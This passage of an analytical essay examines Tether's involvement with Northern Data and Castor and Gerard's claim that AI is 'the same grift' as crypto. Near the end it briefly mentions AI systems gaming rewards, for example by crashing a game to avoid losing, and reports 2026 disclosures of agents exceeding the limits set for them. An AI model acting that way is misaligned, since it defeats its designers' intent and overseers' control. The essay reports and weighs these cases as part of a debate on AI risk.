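Castor and Gerard also suggested that one reason Tether wanted the deal was access to banking. They argued that FTX had in effect been Tether's banker, and that after FTX collapsed, Tether needed another company with accounts in Europe and the United States. Control of Northern Data could have met that need, but they did not identify any payment that Northern Data had moved for Tether, and the idea remains untested.

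They also suggested that Tether was short of dollars. They reasoned that a company with $112 billion of Treasuries and similar assets could earn billions safely, so it had no need to gamble on a struggling miner. They cited Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money*, which explains that a fraud has to keep growing because it earns too little to repay the people it owes. But companies with plenty of cash make risky investments too. Tether later put $775 million into the video platform Rumble in February 2025, according to Knobloch's *Rumble acquires German cloud operator Northern Data*. KPMG's clean opinion on Tether's 2025 accounts makes a shortage by then unlikely.

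### The two executives

Joshua Porter ran Northern Data's American subsidiary, and Gülsen Kama was its finance chief. Both lost their jobs in 2023 and sued in April 2024, saying the company had fired them for raising concerns about its finances. In *Tether and Northern Data. Part III*, Castor and Gerard told readers to treat every sentence about the complaint as if it began with "it is alleged".

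Porter alleged that the company had avoided American tax on its mining profits, and that Thillainathan had told the subsidiary to keep its bitcoin so it would have no gains to report. Kama said that KPMG, then Northern Data's auditor, had asked in February 2023 for proof that the company could stay in business. According to her, Thillainathan told her to look for another auditor or lose her job. In June she ordered the finance staff to preserve all their records, and the company fired her the next day.

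Porter claimed that the company was "borderline insolvent". According to his figures, from around the end of 2022, it had $17 million in cash and was spending $3 million to $4 million a month. It owed $30 million to the German tax office and almost $8 million to others.

| | |
|---|---|
| Cash | $17m |
| Owed | about $38m |
| Shortfall if every creditor demanded payment at once | about $21m |
| Time until the cash ran out if no creditor was paid | 4 to 6 months |

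The American tax bill, which Porter put at tens of millions of dollars, would come on top of this sum. But the sum leaves out everything Northern Data could have sold, including the bitcoin that Porter himself said it was holding. It shows that the company urgently needed money, but not necessarily that it was insolvent.

KPMG's opinion supports that reading. When KPMG signed the 2022 accounts in March 2024, it warned of "material uncertainty" about Northern Data's survival, because the company depended on bitcoin mining and a loan from Tether. By then Tether's credit line was about 16 times the debts Porter had listed, and Northern Data's solvency depended on how long Tether kept supporting it. The company then replaced KPMG with a small Stuttgart firm, which is consistent with Kama's account but does not prove her explanation for the change.

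None of this was tested in court. Northern Data's lawyers moved to dismiss the suit and called it a "textbook example of bad faith litigation", according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miner Northern Data Moves to Dismiss Ex-Employees’ Whistleblower Suit* (2024), but the judge did not rule on the motion. TheEnergyMag's *Court Dismisses Former Staffers’ Suit against Northern Data* (2024) reported that both plaintiffs dropped their claims in October 2024 and that their reasons were unclear. The *Order Dismissing Claims by Plaintiff Gulsen Kama Without Prejudice* (2024), from the US District Court for the Central District of California, closed the case and left Kama free to sue again.

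Northern Data's *Our official statement on the resolution of recent legal action* goes further, claiming that both plaintiffs acknowledged having "misunderstood/misstated the facts" and confirmed that whistleblowing was not why they lost their jobs. If they did say so, that seriously weakens the allegations. But people often agree to particular wording when they settle employment disputes, and Castor and Gerard had warned that such suits frequently end in a confidential settlement.

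### The raids

On 25 September 2025, police and tax investigators raided Northern Data's offices in Frankfurt and its site in Boden, in northern Sweden. The Swedish authorities arrested four people on suspicion of VAT fraud of more than 100 million euros, according to BeBeez's *European investigators raid Northern Data offices over tax fraud allegations, four arrested* (2025).

Investigators want to know whether Northern Data got tax relief on GPUs by saying they were for AI and then used them to mine crypto, according to TweakTown's *European AI cloud company secured tax breaks on NVIDIA AI GPUs*. The difference matters because a business can normally reclaim the VAT it pays on equipment if it uses the equipment to serve paying customers. Sweden's tax agency says that crypto mining does not count, because a miner's reward comes from a network and not from an identifiable customer. In its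 *Media room* (2025), Northern Data replies that its GPU service is "solely dedicated for cloud computing" and that the authorities have misunderstood its older mining business.

By August 2026 no court had found Northern Data guilty of a crime. TheEnergyMag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners’ Pivot to AI* reports that the Swedish tax agency proposed refusing about 48 million euros of VAT claims, including possible penalties, at two of its subsidiaries. Northern Data disputed the proposals and had set no money aside. Another miner, Hive, had already made the same argument over similar claims, lost in two Swedish courts and booked a charge of $84.7 million.

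The investigators are asking much the same question that Castor and Gerard asked in Part I, namely how much of the AI company was really a crypto miner. The subsidiaries under scrutiny include Decentric and the Boden business, which the two had listed among the purchases Northern Data funded with shares. But Castor and Gerard didn't predict a VAT case, and the raids don't confirm the executives' allegations, which concerned American and German taxes.

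### The sale to Rumble

In 2024 Northern Data hoped to combine its cloud and data-centre divisions and list them on Nasdaq at a valuation of $10 billion to $16 billion. The whole company's market value was then $1.4 billion. Castor and Gerard wrote that the company hoped to "lure in enough suckers" during the AI bubble to raise a huge sum, and that Tether and Thillainathan would be the first to benefit.

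The listing never happened. Rumble, a video platform popular with American conservatives, offered shares worth $1.17 billion for Northern Data in August 2025. After the raids it cut the offer to $767 million, according to Bloomberg's *Tether-Backed Rumble to Buy Northern Data at Reduced Price* (2025). Including Northern Data's June 2025 net debt of 546 million euros, the total was about $1.4 billion, less than a seventh of the lowest figure for the listing. The deal closed in June 2026, and Northern Data announced on 17 June that Thillainathan was leaving its management board.

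Castor and Gerard were right that the valuation was absurd. But the sale price isn't a reliable measure of what the company was worth, because Tether held 54% of Northern Data and 48% of Rumble when they agreed the deal. According to Northern Data, Tether also promised to rent up to $150 million of GPU time over two years and to cover up to $200 million of tax liabilities.

These terms don't suggest that Tether was making a quick profit. At the November 2025 price, its 54% stake was worth about $414 million, slightly less than the chips alone had cost. Tether also agreed to exchange half of its €610 million loan for Rumble shares at $7.88 each, when they were trading at about $5.89. The other half became a new loan secured on Northern Data's assets, which is safer for Tether than the original unsecured loan.

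The sale of Peak, Northern Data's bitcoin-mining division, looks worse. The Financial Times found, and TheEnergyMag's *Tether-Linked Entities Reportedly Bought Northern Data’s Bitcoin Mining Unit* (2025) reported, that the buyers included companies directed by Tether's chair, Giancarlo Devasini, and its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino. Edison Group's *Sale of Peak Mining finalised*, which Northern Data paid for, put the price at roughly half that of comparable deals in 2024. If Edison is right, Northern Data's other shareholders lost out to people who ran its majority owner. Castor and Gerard had warned that Tether might use its control of the company for its own purposes, although they were thinking of bank accounts.

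### The business that remains

Rumble now calls itself RUM Group, and Northern Data's business is part of its AI unit, Quake AI. Reiner (2026) reports in *Rumble Sells Two-Thirds of Its Bitcoin for AI Cloud Push* that the unit runs about 22,000 Nvidia GPUs at roughly 85% utilisation and brought in $68.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. If Tether spends its full $150 million evenly over two years, it accounts for about $19 million a quarter, or 27% of the unit's revenue. That is a lot to get from one shareholder, but nearly $50 million a quarter would still come from elsewhere.

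It is less clear whether the business makes money. RUM Group reported its first positive adjusted EBITDA, $4.4 million, but that measure leaves out the falling value of equipment. The 400 million euros for Damoon's chips alone would come to 20 million euros a quarter if spread over five years.

In August 2026 the group signed a much larger contract, worth $13.7 billion over six years, to supply GPU computing from a site in Georgia. *Anthropic is the $13.7 billion GPU customer in Trump-linked RUM Group's deal* (Aslam, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the customer is Anthropic. The contract averages about $2.3 billion a year, roughly six times the group's current revenue. The customer can buy up to 50.8 million RUM shares for a cent each as it places its orders, so the group is giving away equity to win the business. secwatch.observer's *RUM Group signs $13.7B GPU services deal;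 issues warrant for 50.8M shares* (2026) adds that RUM Group needs substantial capital to carry out the contract and remains bound by it even if it cannot raise the money.

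## Is AI "the same grift" as crypto?

In their first AI post, in June 2023, Castor and Gerard wrote that AI was "the same grift" as crypto, and "frequently the same grifters". In effect, they claimed that the people and funds behind AI came from crypto, that they sell it in the same way, and that the product doesn't do what they promise. The last claim matters most, because a product can be useful even if the people selling it are unpleasant.

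Castor and Gerard use "grift" to mean making money from other people's misplaced belief. Fraud is narrower because the seller has to know the claim is false, as in Mashinsky's fraud at Celsius. Hype exaggerates something that exists, and the seller may half believe it, as IBM perhaps did when it announced that "the convergence of AI and blockchain brings new value to business". A company can also simply be wrong, as Facebook seems to have been about how much its assistant M could do without people.

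"Grift" is such a broad word that it can be used to imply dishonesty in a way that is hard to check. Many people profit from AI, and much of what the public believes about it is false, but the 2023 posts usually didn't have enough evidence to show that a particular person was profiting from a belief they knew to be false.

### The people and the funds

The June post named Sequoia Capital, a venture fund that had published a glowing profile of Sam Bankman-Fried and later deleted it. By then Sequoia had filled its home page with AI. Paradigm, a crypto fund, had widened its focus to include AI, and Jeremy Allaire, whose company Circle issues the stablecoin USDC, said that "AI and blockchains are made for each other". Altman had his own crypto project, Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises and gave them tokens. A black market in biometric data had already developed around it.

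The overlap was real, and it grew when crypto miners moved into AI and Tether invested in Northern Data. But it proves little about a fund like Sequoia, which backed Apple and Google long before FTX. Sequoia lost more than $200 million when FTX failed, so it was one of Bankman-Fried's victims as well as one of his promoters. In *A New Bubble Is Forming for AI Startups*, Clark reported that venture capitalists had dropped crypto for AI and were paying steep prices, but she did not expect a "crypto-like pop".

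Worldcoin is better evidence, since Altman co-founded both it and OpenAI. It gives people a reason to distrust his promises, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT works.

Crypto promoters have also attached themselves to AI projects that other people built. In *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party*, Breitman (2023) predicted tokens that would buy access to AI models, reward people for handing over their data, or merely have "AI" or "GPT" in the name. Breitman co-founded the blockchain Tezos, so she had an interest in separating crypto from its grifters, but she also called crypto and AI "basically unrelated".

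Something similar happened to Peter Steinberger, who made the AI assistant now called OpenClaw. According to Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger*, a coin that used the assistant's original name lost 96% of its value in a day. When Steinberger renamed the project, "crypto shills" grabbed its new account on X. Steinberger wasn't part of the crypto grift, and he asked the shills to stop harassing him.

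Some developers were more willing. Goedecke's *Crypto grifters are recruiting open-source AI developers* describes two respected programmers, Geoff Huntley and Steve Yegge, who posted about coins named after their AI coding projects. In a podcast interview, Better Offline's *Hater Season* (2026), Gerard said that Yegge made $300,000 from his coin and that its price went to zero, but added that Yegge was not the scammer.

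The overlap involves more money in politics. In *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White puts the two industries' combined spending on the 2026 US elections at over $400 million. In *Molly White interview*, Gerard writes that "the same guys" are paying for both. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are running competing super-PACs (political funds that can raise unlimited sums). The AI companies are therefore spending some of this money against each other.

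### The way of selling

According to the June post, "artificial intelligence" has never meant any particular technology. Expert systems, Siri, Google Translate and large language models share only a "marketing banner", much as unrelated crypto products shared the name Web3. This is a useful warning, because a company can use the reputation of a system that works to sell one that doesn't. In April 2024, Gerard gave the example in *Pivot to AI* of a firm that offered investors an AI tool for detecting lies in executives' voices. He called voice stress analysis pseudoscience.

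The same post offered a less convincing example. Gerard presented the AI Unleashed Summit to anyone who doubted that AI was "precisely the same rubbish as blockchain". The event promised to teach people to write prompts and compared the experience to being plugged into the Matrix. It sounds dreadful, but people also sell dreadful seminars about property, so a bad seminar is weak evidence that its subject is worthless.

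Castor and Gerard also cited the technology writer Anil Dash, who said that venture capitalists were using the same playbook for AI as for crypto, breaking laws as hard as they can and then getting new laws built around what they have done. Dash traced the playbook to Uber and Airbnb, which weakens the comparison because those companies provide real services, whatever they did to drivers and cities. If the same tactics sold both Uber and Web3, their use for AI isn't evidence that it resembles one more than the other.

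### Whether the product works

A reader who used deep-learning computer vision at work raised this objection under the June post. The reader wrote that AI was overhyped in the way that tidal energy or software for online meetings might be, but "actually works and does useful things", whereas anything built on a blockchain could run more efficiently without it. Gerard replied that there was "interesting stuff that works" and that he wished people would call it whatever it was instead of AI.

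He concedes most of the point in his reply. If parts of AI work, calling the whole field a grift doesn't help to identify them.

Molly White answered the question more carefully in her essay *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (April 2024). She had tried the tools and found them handy for proofreading and some coding, though unreliable. She thought AI did many jobs badly and could not live up to its makers' predictions, which was close to her view of blockchains. But she judged AI more broadly useful, and objected mainly to its harms, such as energy use and the treatment of workers. Castor and Gerard tied their argument to forecasts, whereas White's would still hold if the technology improved, because a better product can still do too much harm.

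In September 2023, Castor and Gerard wrote that the technology was "running out of steam". They said OpenAI had taken three years to follow GPT-3 with GPT-4, which was only "eight instances of GPT-3 in a trenchcoat". They doubted that anyone wanted AI products and wrote that people mostly encountered chatbots' output as spam. The only commercial use they saw was replacing good work with cheap imitations, and they wrote that even for this "the AI just isn't up to the task".

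The clearest evidence against the first forecast comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The analysis appeared on LessWrong, a site Gerard has mocked for years, but mathematicians can check the proofs.

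These results also count against Gerard's claim, in an April 2024 post, that whenever companies said a model had gained an ability nobody trained it for, the ability turned out to be a coincidence or something in its training data. An open problem has no published solution for a model to find in its training data and copy.

The Remote Labor Index tests the claim about replacing work more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) that the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. A client would still get worse work than a professional's on most projects, but "not up to the task" is no longer accurate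 for about two-fifths of them.

Castor and Gerard had some grounds for thinking that building ever larger models was reaching its limits. When a reader pointed out in June 2023 that Altman had said the age of giant models was over, Gerard agreed that OpenAI would struggle to build anything larger than GPT-4. Much of the later progress came from training models to work through problems step by step, which Gerard also did not expect. In April 2024 he criticized a Financial Times story about forthcoming models "capable of 'reasoning'", showing how the headline's claim grew weaker with each paragraph until the companies admitted they hadn't worked out how to do it. His reading of the article was fair, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months later.

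The forecast about demand has held up no better. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice, 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 637 American and British scientists, found that nearly half used AI every day. Scientists are trained to check claims, so they would probably have stopped using AI by now if its only appeal were novelty.

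Castor and Gerard have a better case on reliability. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, also made the model that did so well at freelance work. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the website.

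Gerard wrote in 2024 that hallucinations, false answers that models state as fact, were getting worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that they may now be less common, but that the remaining errors are harder to spot among mostly correct answers. The June post had explained that errors are hard to spot because a chatbot produces right and wrong answers in the same way.

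The same technology can solve problems and also give unreliable answers because some answers are much easier to check than others. A mathematician can throw away a hundred bad proofs and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. Someone who asks a chatbot about voting rules usually doesn't know them, so they can't tell whether the answer is right. The two lawyers in the June post filed a ChatGPT brief full of invented cases without looking the cases up, though they could have.

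The claim that AI in general doesn't do what its sellers promise was overstated in 2023 and is wrong in 2026. The same criticism still holds for particular products, such as Kaedim's, and for chatbots that companies sell as a trustworthy source of facts.

### The shares that FTX bought

Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic complicates the claim that AI and crypto are the same grift. Before FTX collapsed, his firms paid $500 million for a stake of about 8%. Prosecutors said the money came from customers' deposits. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

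The FTX estate sold its Anthropic stake early. Even if later share issues had halved it, the remaining 4% would have been worth $80 billion when Anthropic was briefly valued at $2 trillion after its listing. That is ten times the sum missing from FTX's customer accounts.

This doesn't excuse Bankman-Fried. At his sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, bets it and wins. The customers had not agreed to the bet, and their money wasn't there when they wanted it. But the case shows that how someone raised money is a separate question from what the money bought, and calling something a grift conflates the two. Alameda held FTX's home-made token, but money from the fraud also bought shares in a company with customers.

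Crypto showed that a high price doesn't prove a product is good, and Anthropic's sales are better evidence than its market value. Still, an investigator who judged Anthropic's shares by who bought them would have wrongly concluded that they were worthless.

### Existential risk

In June 2023, Castor and Gerard accepted that an AI takeover was "not impossible" but thought it so remote that worrying about it did harm. They wrote that the scenarios came straight from science fiction, usually from allegories of slave revolts, and went back to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and arguably to *Frankenstein*. They traced the current warnings to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has no formal qualifications in the field. They argued that existing technology was "not within a million miles" of destroying humanity, and that talk of doom gave companies an excuse to ignore the damage they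 were already doing.

The point about fiction is weak, because writers also imagined space travel before engineers managed it. The warnings also predate Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose slightly different from the one people intended, and I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine might design ever better machines.

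The argument that the danger was distant was better, and many researchers shared it in 2023. But it assumed that chatbots were scaled-up autocomplete and would stay that way. The mathematical results mean that calling a system autocomplete is no longer enough to show that the danger is distant. They don't show that extinction is near, since a system that proves theorems may have neither the means nor the tendency to hurt anyone.

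The idea that doom talk serves companies became harder to defend within six months. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Castor and Gerard suspected in *Pivot to AI* that "AI doom cultists" had thrown him out for not being enough of a cultist, and thought the decision had cost Microsoft billions. In a second *Pivot to AI* post that month, they described a company split between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it. After Altman returned, they added that "Venture capital won". If they were right, fear of AI was an obstacle to the business, and the investors fought hard to remove it.

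Castor and Gerard may have been wrong about why the board fired Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that he had withheld information from the board. The board had said much the same in its press release, but Castor and Gerard attributed that statement partly to the way rationalists, as LessWrong's followers call themselves, talk about outsiders.

The most defensible version of their argument is that a company can exploit a fear that other people hold sincerely. They said that Yudkowsky was "completely sincere" and not a charlatan. If the man they blame for the idea believes it, the grifters must be those who repeat it without believing it, but their evidence about Altman is inconsistent. In June they called his fears "entirely vaporware", yet the same post quoted his boast of storing guns, gold and gas masks against disasters that included an attack by AI. By November they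 were calling him an AI doomer, "just not as much as the others".

Castor and Gerard did better with a story about a killer drone. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference that an AI drone, rewarded for destroying missile sites, had killed its operator in a simulation because the operator kept calling off strikes. The press repeated the story. Castor and Gerard reported that no such test had taken place. The Air Force denied running one, and the conference's organisers said the colonel had been describing a thought experiment.

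They also asked why anyone would program an AI that way. A reader who was largely on their side replied that nobody does it on purpose. Designers reward a system for one thing, the reader explained, and it finds another way to earn the reward, such as crashing a computer game to avoid losing. The reader assumed that somebody would notice this during training. In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed real cases in which their agents had exceeded the limits set for them.

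A sceptic can reply that these were containment failures, which better security and legal liability would deal with without anyone having to guess the odds of extinction. Those guesses are poor. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after its board fired Sam Altman, put the chance of doom at 5% to 50%, and Castor and Gerard fairly complained that he never showed how he reached that range.

Someone who worries about extinction can answer that the same fault in a much more capable system would be harder to contain, and that people can't learn from a disaster that kills them all. This also assumes that AI's abilities will grow faster than people's control over them. Castor and Gerard mostly denied that the abilities would grow at all, so they had little to say about control.

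This part of the criticism seems to be more Gerard's than Castor's. He had written about effective altruism before, and he commented under Freethought Blogs' *The AI hype machine might be in trouble* that the two had written the June post partly for fun and that he "got to get stuck into the LessWrong rationalists". Castor also put her name to this criticism, but it relies little on the filings and bank records she had based her crypto stories on.

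### "AI is still Crypto 2"

Gerard has continued to compare AI to crypto since Castor retired. In February 2026, he used the tagline "AI is still Crypto 2" for a blog post about an AI bot. The notes to an undated interview with the podcast Stupid Sexy Privacy describe the AI bubble as a scam "like crypto", funded by venture capital. The emphasis has moved from what the technology can do to how investors fund it.

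His account of how long the boom would last has changed with it. In April 2024 he wrote that AI could not go on as long as bitcoin because it lacked crypto's "Ponzi-like structure" and gave ordinary speculators no way to get rich for free. He relayed a forecast by the writer Ed Zitron that the bubble had about nine months left, which would have taken it to the end of 2024.

On Better Offline, Zitron's own podcast, Gerard said in February 2026 that market forces would have ended the boom by then, but it had lasted because it was "fundamentally a venture capital scam", which everyone involved had a reason to keep going. This explained AI's survival by its similarity to crypto, although the earlier prediction that it would end soon had relied on its being different from crypto. He never mentioned the simpler possibility that customers were paying for something they wanted.

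The interview's main example was SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, which gave OpenAI more than $20 billion in cash and could then value its stake at $41.5 billion. It is reasonable to doubt that gain, because investors in a private company largely set its price themselves when they negotiate a funding round, and a paper profit can vanish when they try to sell. But a valuation can be too high without anyone running a scam, and OpenAI's planned listing would let outside buyers decide what the shares are worth.
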